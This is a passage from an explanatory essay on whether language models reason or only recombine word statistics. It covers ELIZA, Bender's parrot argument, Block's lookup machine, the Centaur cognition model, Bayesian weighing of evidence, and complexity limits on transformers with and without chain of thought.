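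The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through the passage sentence by sentence. He replies to the objection that the training text is full of people sharing their thoughts by saying that it records their words but not the intent behind them. He finds it harder to defend the claim that the generated text reflects no model of the reader, because companies use people's ratings to adjust models to an imagined reader. He uses the phrase more narrowly, to mean a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability. Such a system might still be able to work out a sum.

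### Why readers supply the meaning

Sceptics who say that models only manipulate form need to explain why the results seem so meaningful. Their favourite example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT between 1964 and 1966. Keywords in the user's sentence triggered rules for taking it apart (Weizenbaum, 1966). Bender describes how the program turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping the pronouns and adding a stock phrase. The word "everybody" could trigger "Who in particular are you thinking of?"

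The best-known version of ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who would be expected to turn a patient's statements into questions, so Weizenbaum did not have to give the program any knowledge of the world. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *ELIZA*, he wanted to demonstrate how easy it is to simulate understanding, and was dismayed that many people took the conversations seriously. Bender recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she used the program, and that psychologists hoped it would make therapy more widely available. People now call this tendency to credit a fluent program with thought the ELIZA effect.

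Bender's explanation comes from research on conversation. She argues that readers work out what a writer meant by considering what the writer probably knows and believes, though people tend to assume that readers just unpack a meaning the writer put into the words. In an example from one of her lecture slides, someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. When the other person says yes, the first takes this as advice to bring the umbrella, and the other objects that they never said so. Readers infer intentions from a chatbot's text in the same way and, in Bender's words, end up "imagining a mind that isn't there".

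ELIZA shows that a reader's impression of a mind is poor evidence that there is one. The impression isn't evidence against a mind either, because readers interpret a letter from a friend in the same way. We know that ELIZA didn't understand its users because Weizenbaum wrote its rules and could show them, whereas nobody wrote the rules that a transformer follows. The ELIZA effect also has little bearing on a correct answer to a long calculation, which is correct whether or not anyone reads a meaning into it.

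The words researchers use for their programs can create the same illusion in the researchers. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott called such words "wishful mnemonics". If a programmer names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND", he wrote, the name assumes what the programmer was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that it carries out some part of understanding. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) applies the warning to terms like "reasoning" and "chain of thought".

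The warning is good because a company can call a model's intermediate text "thinking" without having shown that it is. But McDermott condemned the programmer only "until proven innocent", so his complaint allows for evidence that a name is accurate. Bender and Inie go further and write that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. If they would accept neither performance nor any other kind of evidence, their position is open to Gilestro's charge of a mimicry trap.

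### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati, who works on automated planning at Arizona State University, hypothesizes that models do "approximate retrieval" instead of reasoning. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he placed it between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. The training text contains a great many worked problems, which training blends in the model's weights. In his view, when the model is given a new problem, it produces something that resembles the solutions to similar ones, and may piece it together from several.

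On this view, a reasoning model's intermediate text helps by adding words to the context that make a suitable solution more likely to come next. These words can help without describing any steps the model took. If so, irrelevant intermediate text should sometimes work as well as correct steps, and Kambhampati's group has reported such a case.

This view also predicts that models will fail on longer versions of problems they can otherwise solve. Someone who knows how to add can add numbers of any length, given enough time. A system that relies on similar examples should do worse once a problem needs more steps than its training covered. Kambhampati calls this limit the "inference horizon", and he thinks researchers at Apple observed it in 2025, when they found that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on harder versions of puzzles. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that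 those results came from a quirk in how developers trained models at the time, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Kambhampati can reply that the horizon has moved because newer training covers longer problems. To test that reply, someone would have to predict a particular model's horizon in advance.

Approximate retrieval could also explain why models have improved so quickly at mathematics and programming. Programs and proofs are easy to check automatically, so reinforcement learning can give the model many more examples of successful steps to draw on. In some systems, other software also checks the answers before anyone sees them. Suppose each of a model's guesses at a problem has a 1% chance of being correct. With 300 independent guesses and a perfect checker, the chance of finding at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, even if the model hasn't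 learned a general method.

But we would also expect rapid progress where answers can be checked if models were learning to reason. Automatic rewards would strengthen a general method as readily as they would add to a stock of examples, and a checker would catch a careless reasoner's mistakes as well as a guesser's. The pattern therefore favours neither explanation. Problems that don't closely resemble any in the training text would be more informative, which is one reason people argue over how new the recent mathematical results are. Kambhampati doesn't dismiss those results. He told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times", and he objects mainly to people who claim to know why the models succeed.

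### Grounding, recall and understanding

"It's just word statistics" can express any of three theses, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

| Thesis | What it denies | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No grounding | That the model's words connect to anything outside text | Success at a task that requires such a connection, by a model that had only text to learn from |
| No computation beyond recall | That the model combines intermediate results in a way that works on new cases | Success where remembered answers would be wrong, or finding such a procedure inside the model |
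| No understanding | That the model grasps what words mean | Nothing, until someone defines understanding by something observable |

A system can compute without grounding, as a pocket calculator does when it works out sums it has never stored. Grounding doesn't guarantee computation either, since a supermarket scanner connects barcodes on real tins to the word "tomatoes" just by looking them up. Bender and Koller's octopus lacks any experience of coconuts, but they made him hyper-intelligent and able to generalise, so he is a poor example of a creature that can't reason. Their argument doesn't rule out his solving a logic puzzle in which none of the words refer to anything he knows. The parrot definition, by contrast, combines the first two theses, because it describes a system that stitches together sequences it has seen, without reference to meaning.

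Bender and Koller describe an experiment that could count against the first thesis. A model learns from English text and unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. If it could do this reliably, it would have discovered the connection from text and pictures alone. Other versions of the thesis are harder to test. Salvaggio considers a model that can look up whether a train has left the station, and says this changes little about meaning, because the model receives the timetable as more text. By that standard, no answer a model gives about trains could show that its words are about them.

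The second thesis matters most for whether models reason, and it is also the easiest to test. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that he wants an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". People can test for that without agreeing on what "reasoning" means.

Understanding is harder to define, as Bender and Koller's discussion of translation shows. By 2018 researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that their conclusion would seem to be contradicted if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. That could be true, but deciding after every success that the task didn't require understanding would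 be another case of the mimicry trap.

### Which statistics, and which algorithm?

The main reply to the sceptics is that we can't tell which algorithm a process uses just from knowing that it is statistical. Bender's description fits both a model that calculates the answers to sums and one that has stored them, since both output likely next words. Her hypothesis is therefore an alternative to reasoning only if she adds that the model finds its probabilities without combining intermediate results.

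Bender answers that people who claim the model can reason bear the burden of proof. She argues that they extrapolate from scores on a limited set of test questions, and that their claims are unsupported without a theory of how the system beats chance. BERT's shortcuts are a good reason to ask for more than a score. But "it only recombines word sequences" is also a claim about how the system works, and failures on a limited set of questions don't establish it any better than successes establish reasoning. We also don't demand a full theory when we judge other people's reasoning.

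Bender and Koller can also argue that the choice of algorithm doesn't matter, because every algorithm would be working on form alone. This is a reasonable defence of the claim about grounding, but it requires them to give up the claim about reasoning, since an algorithm that works on form alone can still add.

Bender and Koller also argue that, because people constantly say new things, the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up if it had not learned meaning. No finite system can do that, so a model that keeps responding well to new requests must be doing something other than looking up replies, whether or not its words have any connection to the world.

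Kambhampati's answer is more useful because he names a kind of algorithm. He finds it implausible that a language model would work through a problem step by step before giving the solution, because its training makes guessing the solution much easier. Guessing is plausible for problems that resemble many others in the training text, but much less so for adding two ten-digit numbers, because there are far too many sums to store. A model could instead retrieve the sum of each pair of digits and carry the one when needed, like children who have memorised their addition tables. Each step would be retrieval, but the procedure would combine intermediate results in a way that works on new numbers.

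## The case that output alone leaves the mechanism undecided

A program that calculates a sum and a program that looks it up can print the same answer. Some researchers and philosophers hold that, likewise, many different mechanisms could produce the text a language model writes, so neither its admirers nor its sceptics can identify the mechanism from the text alone.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing any system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementation level is the machinery that carries out the procedure. Different procedures can solve the same problem, just as different species of bird fly with different patterns of flapping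 and soaring. A correct answer shows that a model has solved a problem, but several algorithms might have led to it.

### A machine that looks up every reply

The best-known example comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argues against a definition of intelligence based on Alan Turing's test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Under the definition, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

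Block imagined a test that lasts an hour. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in that time, so in principle a large team could list every one in which the second party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works like this:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
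3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

The machine passes, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Nobody who knows the man's method would take his brilliant moves as evidence that he is a brilliant player.

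This proves that the capacity to converse sensibly doesn't guarantee intelligence. The machine only has to be conceivable for the argument to work, because Block was attacking a definition of intelligence. Nobody could build it, since its list would contain 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations by a rough estimate that Block discusses.

Block claims only that at least one kind of processing is unintelligent. His argument doesn't prove that fluent machines lack intelligence, or that conversation is no evidence of it. He admits he can't say exactly what his machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" in how it processes information. But he says one can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better definition.

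Philosophers call the machine Blockhead. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally Blockheads, since they write new text and can memorise only a limited amount. This is a good reply, but it relies on facts about what is inside the model. Block anticipated a similar reply, in which a defender of the definition might add that an intelligent system must manage without resources that grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. He answered that this concedes his point, because the new definition depends partly on how the system produces its replies.

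*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. But Block designed the machine to reply sensibly to everything. A judge could ask about this morning's news, but Block notes that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe wouldn't know the news either.

### Command of language and the use of language

Block's machine is imaginary, but neuroscientists have found that language and thought can work separately in real people. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) uses this evidence to distinguish two abilities. Formal linguistic competence is command of the language itself, such as knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" couldn't, and that "a days" is wrong although "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional linguistic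 competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people think.

Brain scans show that a network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or read computer code. People with global aphasia, which often follows a stroke, have lost almost all their ability to speak and to understand speech. Some of them can still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations. If these abilities depended on the language network, severe damage to it should have impaired them too.

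Mahowald and colleagues conclude that people commit two fallacies about language models: assuming that anything good at language must be good at thought, and assuming that anything bad at thought must be a bad model of language. These assumptions are logically equivalent, since each is the contrapositive of the other, but different people tend to make them. Someone impressed by a chatbot may conclude that it thinks, while a critic who sees it make a silly mistake may conclude that it has learned nothing about English.

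Aphasia, however, is evidence of thought without language, whereas a fluent machine that couldn't reason would have language without thought. Semantic dementia is a closer parallel. People with this degenerative disease can still speak, but they lose knowledge of the world, such as the fact that pumpkins are usually orange, and they struggle even when tested with pictures. The parallel is still imperfect, because losing this kind of knowledge isn't the same as losing the ability to reason.

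*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in adults don't show that language and thought develop separately. It adds that language may influence many kinds of thinking that tests of people with aphasia leave out. Mahowald and colleagues accept some of this, noting that babies learn new categories more easily when they hear a name for them, and that children who gain access to language late are also late to develop social reasoning.

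A division of labour in the brain does not have to carry over to a transformer, which learns grammar and everything else by adjusting one set of weights. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) investigates whether it does by examining the models' internals.

Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of their time close to human level in English grammar but patchy at reasoning. GPT-3, for example, could add two-digit numbers but was much worse with three digits. That verdict on reasoning is out of date. Millière and Buckner report that leading models now match or exceed people on tests of advanced mathematics and graduate-level science. The distinction between grammar and reasoning still matters, because those scores are evidence about reasoning in a way that good grammar is not. Even then, Mahowald and colleagues thought that a model trained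 only on text could in principle acquire much of functional competence, which includes reasoning, because people put so much of what they know into words.

### Centaur and the ascription fallacy

The same problem arises when a model imitates people's decisions. Binz and colleagues made Centaur by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contain more than ten million human decisions. Centaur predicts people's choices across a wide range of experiments, and its makers consider it a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition.

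In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) reply with the LAPITHS framework and warn against the "ascription fallacy", which is treating human-level performance as evidence of human-like computation and then using theories about people to explain the machine's output. Centaur was trained to match human choices, so it would probably match them whatever mechanism it had learned.

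Da Pelo and colleagues used the two-step task, one of the main tests in the Centaur study, to show how little a good fit proves. A player chooses one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The player then chooses one of two aliens there, who may hand over treasure. Each alien's chance of doing so changes slowly. The most revealing choice comes after a player finds treasure following an unusual flight. A player who just repeats whatever worked will take the same rocket again, while one who considers how the rockets behave will switch, because the other rocket is more likely to reach that planet. People's choices show a mixture of the two strategies.

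Da Pelo and colleagues gave five general-purpose models a description of the task and its rewards, but did not train them on the psychology experiments. They measured fit as the average surprisal of people's choices, using natural logarithms. Lower surprisal means a better fit. The last column converts each average into the equivalent probability for a single choice.

| System | Average surprisal | Equivalent probability |
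|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.58 | 56% |
| Psychologists' model of the task | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, without Centaur's training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |

The gap between Centaur and Llama 4 Maverick could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.095), but Centaur's lead over the other four general-purpose models was statistically significant.

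This result is weaker than it looks, because the five models could retrieve a file, which the human players didn't have, listing which aliens would hand over treasure on the current turn. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed that information, the average surprisal rose to 0.67 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.69 for GPT-5.1, close to what guessing would give. They also accept that the comparison with Centaur is only approximate, because they estimated the five models' probabilities by asking for each decision 150 times, whereas Centaur's figure came directly from its token probabilities. Their point about Centaur's training doesn't depend on the experiment, though.

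Binz and colleagues also reported that Centaur's training brought its internal activity closer to human brain activity. They used the model's internal activity to predict brain scans of people doing the two-step task, and the correlation peaked at about 0.37. Da Pelo and colleagues instead asked general-purpose models to write down an activity level for each of 14 brain regions after every decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers had an average correlation of 0.93 with the human scans.

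These two correlations aren't comparable. Centaur's tests what its internal activity can predict, while Gemini's tests whether a written list has the same pattern of high and low regions as a scan. The instructions for writing the list also included an example of such a pattern, so a model could have scored well by repeating it with small changes. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that a correlation across regions is a weak test. Their conclusion is fair, but it doesn't show that the test Centaur passed is equally weak.

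They then scored Centaur on four features that people are thought to use in this task, and found only one, the ability to retain information between the first choice and the outcome. Centaur's weights don't change as it plays, and it has nothing like the human limit of three or four items in working memory. Da Pelo and colleagues also say that it has no explicit representation of where each rocket is likely to go, because it computes its answer in a single forward pass. But a forward pass has many layers, and researchers would have to study Centaur's internal activity to find out whether any of them represent those probabilities.

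Even if all these scores are right, they show only that Centaur is a poor model of how people choose, not that it can't reason. A better working memory is hardly a defect in a reasoner. Da Pelo and colleagues compare AI systems to aeroplanes, which don't explain how birds fly, but aeroplanes do fly. Block made a similar point about Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work very differently from ours. He wrote that denying they were intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism".

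### How far fluency should change the odds

Evidence that can't settle a question can still change the odds, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let R be the hypothesis that a model reasons, and E some evidence about it:

P(R | E) / P(not R | E) = [P(R) / P(not R)] × [P(E | R) / P(E | not R)]

The new odds that the model reasons are the old odds times how much more likely the evidence is if it reasons than if it doesn't.

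Suppose, for illustration, that a model that reasons has a 0.99 probability of writing fluently, and one that doesn't reason has a 0.95 probability. Someone who starts with even odds that a model reasons, then sees it write fluently, should multiply those odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04. This raises the probability that the model reasons from 50% to about 51%, so its fluency is almost no evidence of reasoning.

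Suppose the model takes a test that a reasoner passes with probability 0.8 and a non-reasoner with probability 0.1. The test might be a familiar puzzle with one rule changed, so that the remembered answer is wrong. A pass multiplies the odds that the model reasons by 8, which raises the probability from 50% to 89%. A failure lowers it to 18%. But if the training text contained many puzzles with the same change, a non-reasoner might pass with probability 0.6, and then a pass would raise the probability only to 57%. Much of the disagreement between people like Kambhampati and their opponents is about how likely a non-reasoner is to pass.

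The 0.95 for fluency depends on what a model that doesn't reason would be like. If it were a simple n-gram model, the number should be far lower. Mahowald and colleagues gave a three-word model of *Moby Dick* the phrase "The meaning of life is", and its continuation began "gulped and gone, bleeds with keenest anguish". GPT-2's continuation was grammatical, though not entirely sensible. They also report that GPT-2 often reused sequences of up to four words from its training text, but that most of its longer sequences were new, so its fluency didn't come from copying long passages.

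Here is the same calculation with three hypotheses that start out equally likely, again with invented numbers.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of long, fluent text | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reasons | 33.3% | 0.99 | 51.0% |
| It blends learned patterns without reasoning | 33.3% | 0.95 | 48.9% |
| It is a simple n-gram model | 33.3% | 0.001 | 0.05% |

Fluency over long passages almost rules out the n-gram model but leaves the other two hypotheses almost equally likely. Someone who considered only reasoning and n-grams would conclude that the model almost certainly reasons, even though the evidence shows only that it isn't an n-gram model.

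*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice to researchers who use language models to explain human thought. It recommends comparing a model with simpler ones, including n-gram models, and focusing on cases where rival theories predict different results. A model can match people closely on average and still fail in those cases.

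### Words such as "believes"

People need words for what models do even while the mechanism is undecided, but the computer scientist Murray Shanahan advises caution with "believes" and "knows". In his example, a man called Bob and a chatbot are asked which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Although it is natural to say that both knew, Bob can check a map, argue with his friends and change his mind, while a bare language model only computes which words are likely to come next. People also say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, which is harmless because nobody means it literally. With chatbots, people can more easily slip into taking such words literally, and they may come to expect abilities that the system lacks.

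Shanahan doesn't want to ban these words. He thinks "believes" becomes more appropriate when a model is part of a larger system that can check its statements against outside sources, images or the physical world. This part of his argument is stronger because it concerns what the system can do. His claim that a bare model has no beliefs because it just predicts sequences comes close to the redescription fallacy.

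He is more open to the idea that models reason. An inference can be valid even if the words in it are made up, so a model's lack of contact with the world is no reason to deny that it reasons. But he thinks we would have to find a mechanism inside the model that follows the logic before we could trust its arguments as fully as those of a theorem-proving program.

### Does this ask more of machines than of people?

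People judge one another's reasoning by behaviour, so it can seem unfair to insist on examining a model's internals. Ku and colleagues point out that psychologists faced the same difficulty before they had modern tools for studying the brain. They inferred what they could about the human mind from reaction times, patterns of errors and carefully designed experiments. If behaviour can help identify an algorithm in people, it should be able to do so in models too.

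We treat models and people differently partly because we are applying the same rule to different facts. A model is much more likely than a person to have seen similar questions before. We also give a person less credit when we learn that the performance was borrowed, as with the man who copies grandmasters' moves. To the objection that people might work like his machine, Block replied that experiments in cognitive psychology count overwhelmingly against that possibility.

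A fair standard also has to allow for misleading failures. Millière and Buckner argue that a model's performance, good or poor, is only defeasible evidence of its underlying competence, meaning that further evidence can overturn a conclusion drawn from it. A model may fail a test because of something unrelated to the ability being tested, such as the wording of a question, and examiners make allowances for this when they test people.

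Anyone who would reject every possible behavioural test until they had seen the mechanism can fairly be accused of a double standard. Block showed that a non-reasoner could conceivably pass any conversation test of a fixed length, but this applies to a colleague as much as to a model. In practice, we only have to rule out mechanisms that could really exist. Suppose a reasoner has a 0.8 probability of passing a test like the changed puzzle, and a non-reasoner has a 0.1 probability. Passing three independent tests of this kind would then turn even odds that the model reasons into odds of 512 to 1. But if the same shortcut solves all three puzzles, passing them is little better evidence than passing one.

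## How much computation next-word prediction demands

Recall is the simplest alternative to reasoning, but no language model could store a prediction for everything it might read. Suppose a program kept one entry for every possible context of 20 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000. It would need

50,000²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

entries, or about 10⁹⁴. The observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Like Block's conversation machine, the table is conceivable but impossible to build.

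Nearly all possible 20-token contexts are gibberish that nobody will ever write. A training text of 10 trillion tokens contains at most 10 trillion different 20-token contexts, and a few large disks could hold the whole text. New documents will keep producing contexts that the text lacks, but a program can often use a shorter match instead. Perhaps nobody has ever written "the lighthouse keeper's nephew poured himself a cup of", but many people have written "poured himself a cup of", usually followed by "tea" or "coffee". So the size of a table listing every possible context doesn't rule out recall, and we need to know how well a program can predict by looking up partial matches.

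### How far lookup gets

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built a very large system of this kind in *Infini-gram*. A table of counts for five-token sequences in 1.4 trillion tokens of text would need 28 terabytes, and tables for longer sequences would need far more. Their program instead stores the text itself with a sorted index of every position in it, and can find any sequence in milliseconds. To predict the next token, it finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the context that also occurs in the stored text, and predicts whatever followed that run.

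The program searched an index of 360 billion tokens, which excluded documents that overlapped too much with the test passages. It gave the actual next token more than half the probability 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a model limited to five-token sequences. The median match was six tokens long. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, accuracy rose above 75%.

The program's 47% accuracy is well above the 29% that people achieved in Shlegeris and colleagues' guessing game, although the texts and tokens were different. So a program can predict text better than people do without combining any intermediate results. The program was good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases and the names of institutions, but poor at predicting the first token of a name, which would require knowing a fact or reasoning like a detective.

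These figures compare lookup with human text. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares lookup with a transformer. The main model had 160 million weights and was trained on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Nguyen tried to match its predictions with rules that use up to seven tokens of context. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed those three words in the training text. Another leaves out "tired", and a third accepts any word in its place. There are 378 such rules.

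For each prediction, Nguyen chose the rule that came closest to the transformer's own prediction. That rule and the transformer ranked the same next token as most likely 79% of the time, or 68% for a larger model trained on Wikipedia. A single rule fixed in advance, which always used the longest match of up to seven tokens, agreed with the transformer only 56.7% of the time.

This difference matters because choosing the rule may take most of the computation. Suppose one rule predicts that the butler did it and another predicts the gardener. If we choose between them by looking at the transformer's answer, the transformer has worked out who did it. Nguyen similarly calls the rules descriptions of the predictions, not explanations, and adds that the best current models clearly go well beyond n-gram rules. Even the small model's predictions moved away from the simplest rules during training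 and kept getting closer to the rules with the longest contexts.

### When the next word requires solving a puzzle

Lookup works badly when every text contains a new problem. Imagine a book of puzzles about who will come to a party. Each puzzle lists some rules, followed by a solution picked at random from all the guest lists that obey them. One entry reads, "If Bob comes, then Ann or Cara comes. If Dan comes, Ann comes. Solution: Ann …" The next word is "comes" or "stays".

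We can find the right probability by counting the lists that obey the rules. If Ann comes, both rules hold whatever the other three do, which gives 8 lists. If Ann stays away, Dan must stay away too, and Bob can come only with Cara, which leaves 3. The probability of "comes" is therefore 8/11, or about 0.73. A program could check all 16 combinations for four guests almost instantly, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations for 100 guests.

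Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that, for texts like this, predicting the first word of the solution can be vastly harder than checking the finished text. Anyone can quickly check a finished text by going through the rules and seeing whether the list obeys them. But suppose we add a new guest, Zoe, at the top of the list in any puzzle, and say that the rules apply only if she comes. The new puzzle always has a solution, because Zoe can stay away, but "Zoe comes" has a probability above zero only if the original puzzle has a solution. A program that always got that probability right could therefore be used to determine whether any puzzle of this kind has a solution.

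Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem. Most of them believe that no program can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's length n, such as n² or n³. Lin and colleagues make a slightly stronger assumption, that this remains impossible even with a polynomial amount of information worked out in advance. A model's weights are information of this kind, so on this assumption no amount of training could produce a model that quickly computes all these probabilities, or even estimates them all to within a constant factor. A lookup table could store the probabilities, but its size would have to grow exponentially with the puzzle's length.

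The result shows that perfect prediction can require far more than recall, as Sutskever and Yudkowsky argued. It also shows that perfect prediction is too high a standard, since no efficient reasoner could meet it. But the result applies to the hardest puzzles as they get longer, and people mostly publish puzzles that other people can solve. It leaves open how often ordinary text contains problems that are too big to look up but small enough to work out.

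A model can get around the limit by producing hidden symbols before the visible text. It can then find a solution first and write the puzzle and answer afterwards. Hidden symbols produced after the visible text don't help, because the model has already had to predict the hard word by then.

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) found in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that this kind of difficulty can affect a whole text, not just a few words in it. They proved the common claim that predicting text is the same as compressing it, to within two bits, for compression methods that preserve the alphabetical order of texts. The claim probably fails for other methods. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying two large primes seems to be, then there are texts that a fast program can compress perfectly but that every fast next-token predictor predicts badly, with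 an excess loss that grows at least in proportion to the text's length. Yudkowsky's list of products followed by their prime factors illustrates this. A program can compress the list by storing the primes and multiplying them later to recover the products, but a next-token predictor sees each product first and has to factor it to predict the primes.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

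These limits apply to any fast predictor. A transformer faces a tighter limit because it has a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions at once, so the model can do many computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence.

Researchers study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest route from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates, including gates that output the majority value of their inputs. *Let Me Think!* (2025) studies written steps using a proof that a function in TC⁰ can match the output of any fixed-depth transformer almost exactly. If a problem is outside TC⁰, such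 a transformer can't solve it in one pass for inputs of every length.

Several ordinary-looking problems are probably outside TC⁰, although nobody has proved it. One is deciding whether a list of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another. Another is tracking the order of five cups through a long series of swaps. A third is working out everything that follows from a long list of rules such as "if A and B, then C".

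"For inputs of every length" is an important qualification. To find the combined effect of 1,000 swaps, one can combine them in pairs, then pair the 500 results, and so on, which takes only 10 rounds. A million swaps take 20. A transformer with 100 layers might fit in that many rounds, so the theorem doesn't rule out its tracking the cups through any text it is likely to be given. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) finds that a model probably gains power if its depth grows even slightly with the length of the input, whereas making it wider hardly helps. For the if-then rules, however, nobody knows a similar shortcut, and the conclusions may have to be drawn one at a time.

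Writing out intermediate steps removes much of the limit, because each new pass can use all the model's layers to build on what it has already written. To track the cups, the model can write down their order after each swap, so each pass has to work out only one swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with fixed depth can imitate any circuit of polynomial size if it writes out enough steps.

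In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a given number of chain-of-thought steps adds to what a transformer can compute on an input of length n.

| Written steps | What a fixed-depth transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of the cups |
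| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

The results in the last two rows assume a slightly idealised transformer, and they show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Most of the theorems in this field are about models that read a string and output yes or no. Yang and colleagues found that many of these theorems still hold for models that predict the next token. For instance, one idealised type of transformer can't determine whether a string has an even number of 1s, and it can't do so as a language model either. But some other types become slightly more powerful when they predict token by token.

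Even very simple passes are enough for any computation if the model can write unlimited steps. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) designed a set of 2,027 rules that can imitate any computer program. Each rule matches two symbols and specifies which one or two symbols to write. They found a prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly. The model is therefore a general-purpose computer when it runs in a loop on an unlimited string of symbols, with some changes to the usual way of generating text. Each pass only has to retrieve a rule, much as adding long numbers only requires memorised addition tables. However, Schuurmans and colleagues supplied the rules, and the model only had to follow them.

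The limit on a single pass weakens the example of the physics professor who thinks in silence and then answers. If the professor's thinking took many steps, each depending on the last, the transcript leaves out the steps that a transformer would need to write down. A base model trained on the transcript has to get from the question to the first word of the answer with a fixed number of layers. A reasoning model can write out intermediate steps, although they may not reflect how it reached the answer.

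### What a limited predictor has to learn

So far, limits on computation have only made prediction harder. They can also make a predictor learn more. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of how much a predictor with limited computing power can learn from data. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

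P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average surprisal of the data under that program. The epiplexity of the data is |P*|, the length of the program that minimizes the sum of the two terms. The average surprisal under P* is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part of the data that still looks random.

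Epiplexity is high when a long program predicts a string much better than any short one can. A string of coin flips has almost none, because no program can do better than the very short one that gives heads and tails equal chances. A string that just repeats 01 also has very little, since a short program predicts it perfectly. Epiplexity also depends on how long the program is allowed to run. For example, a good random-number generator turns a short starting number into a long string of digits. With unlimited time, a program could find the starting number and predict every digit, but a fast program can't tell the digits from random ones and can learn nothing from them.

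Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler estimate is the area under the loss curve above its final level. A loss that keeps falling for a long time suggests the network is learning a lot of structure. A loss that never falls, or that drops at once and stays flat, means there was little to learn.

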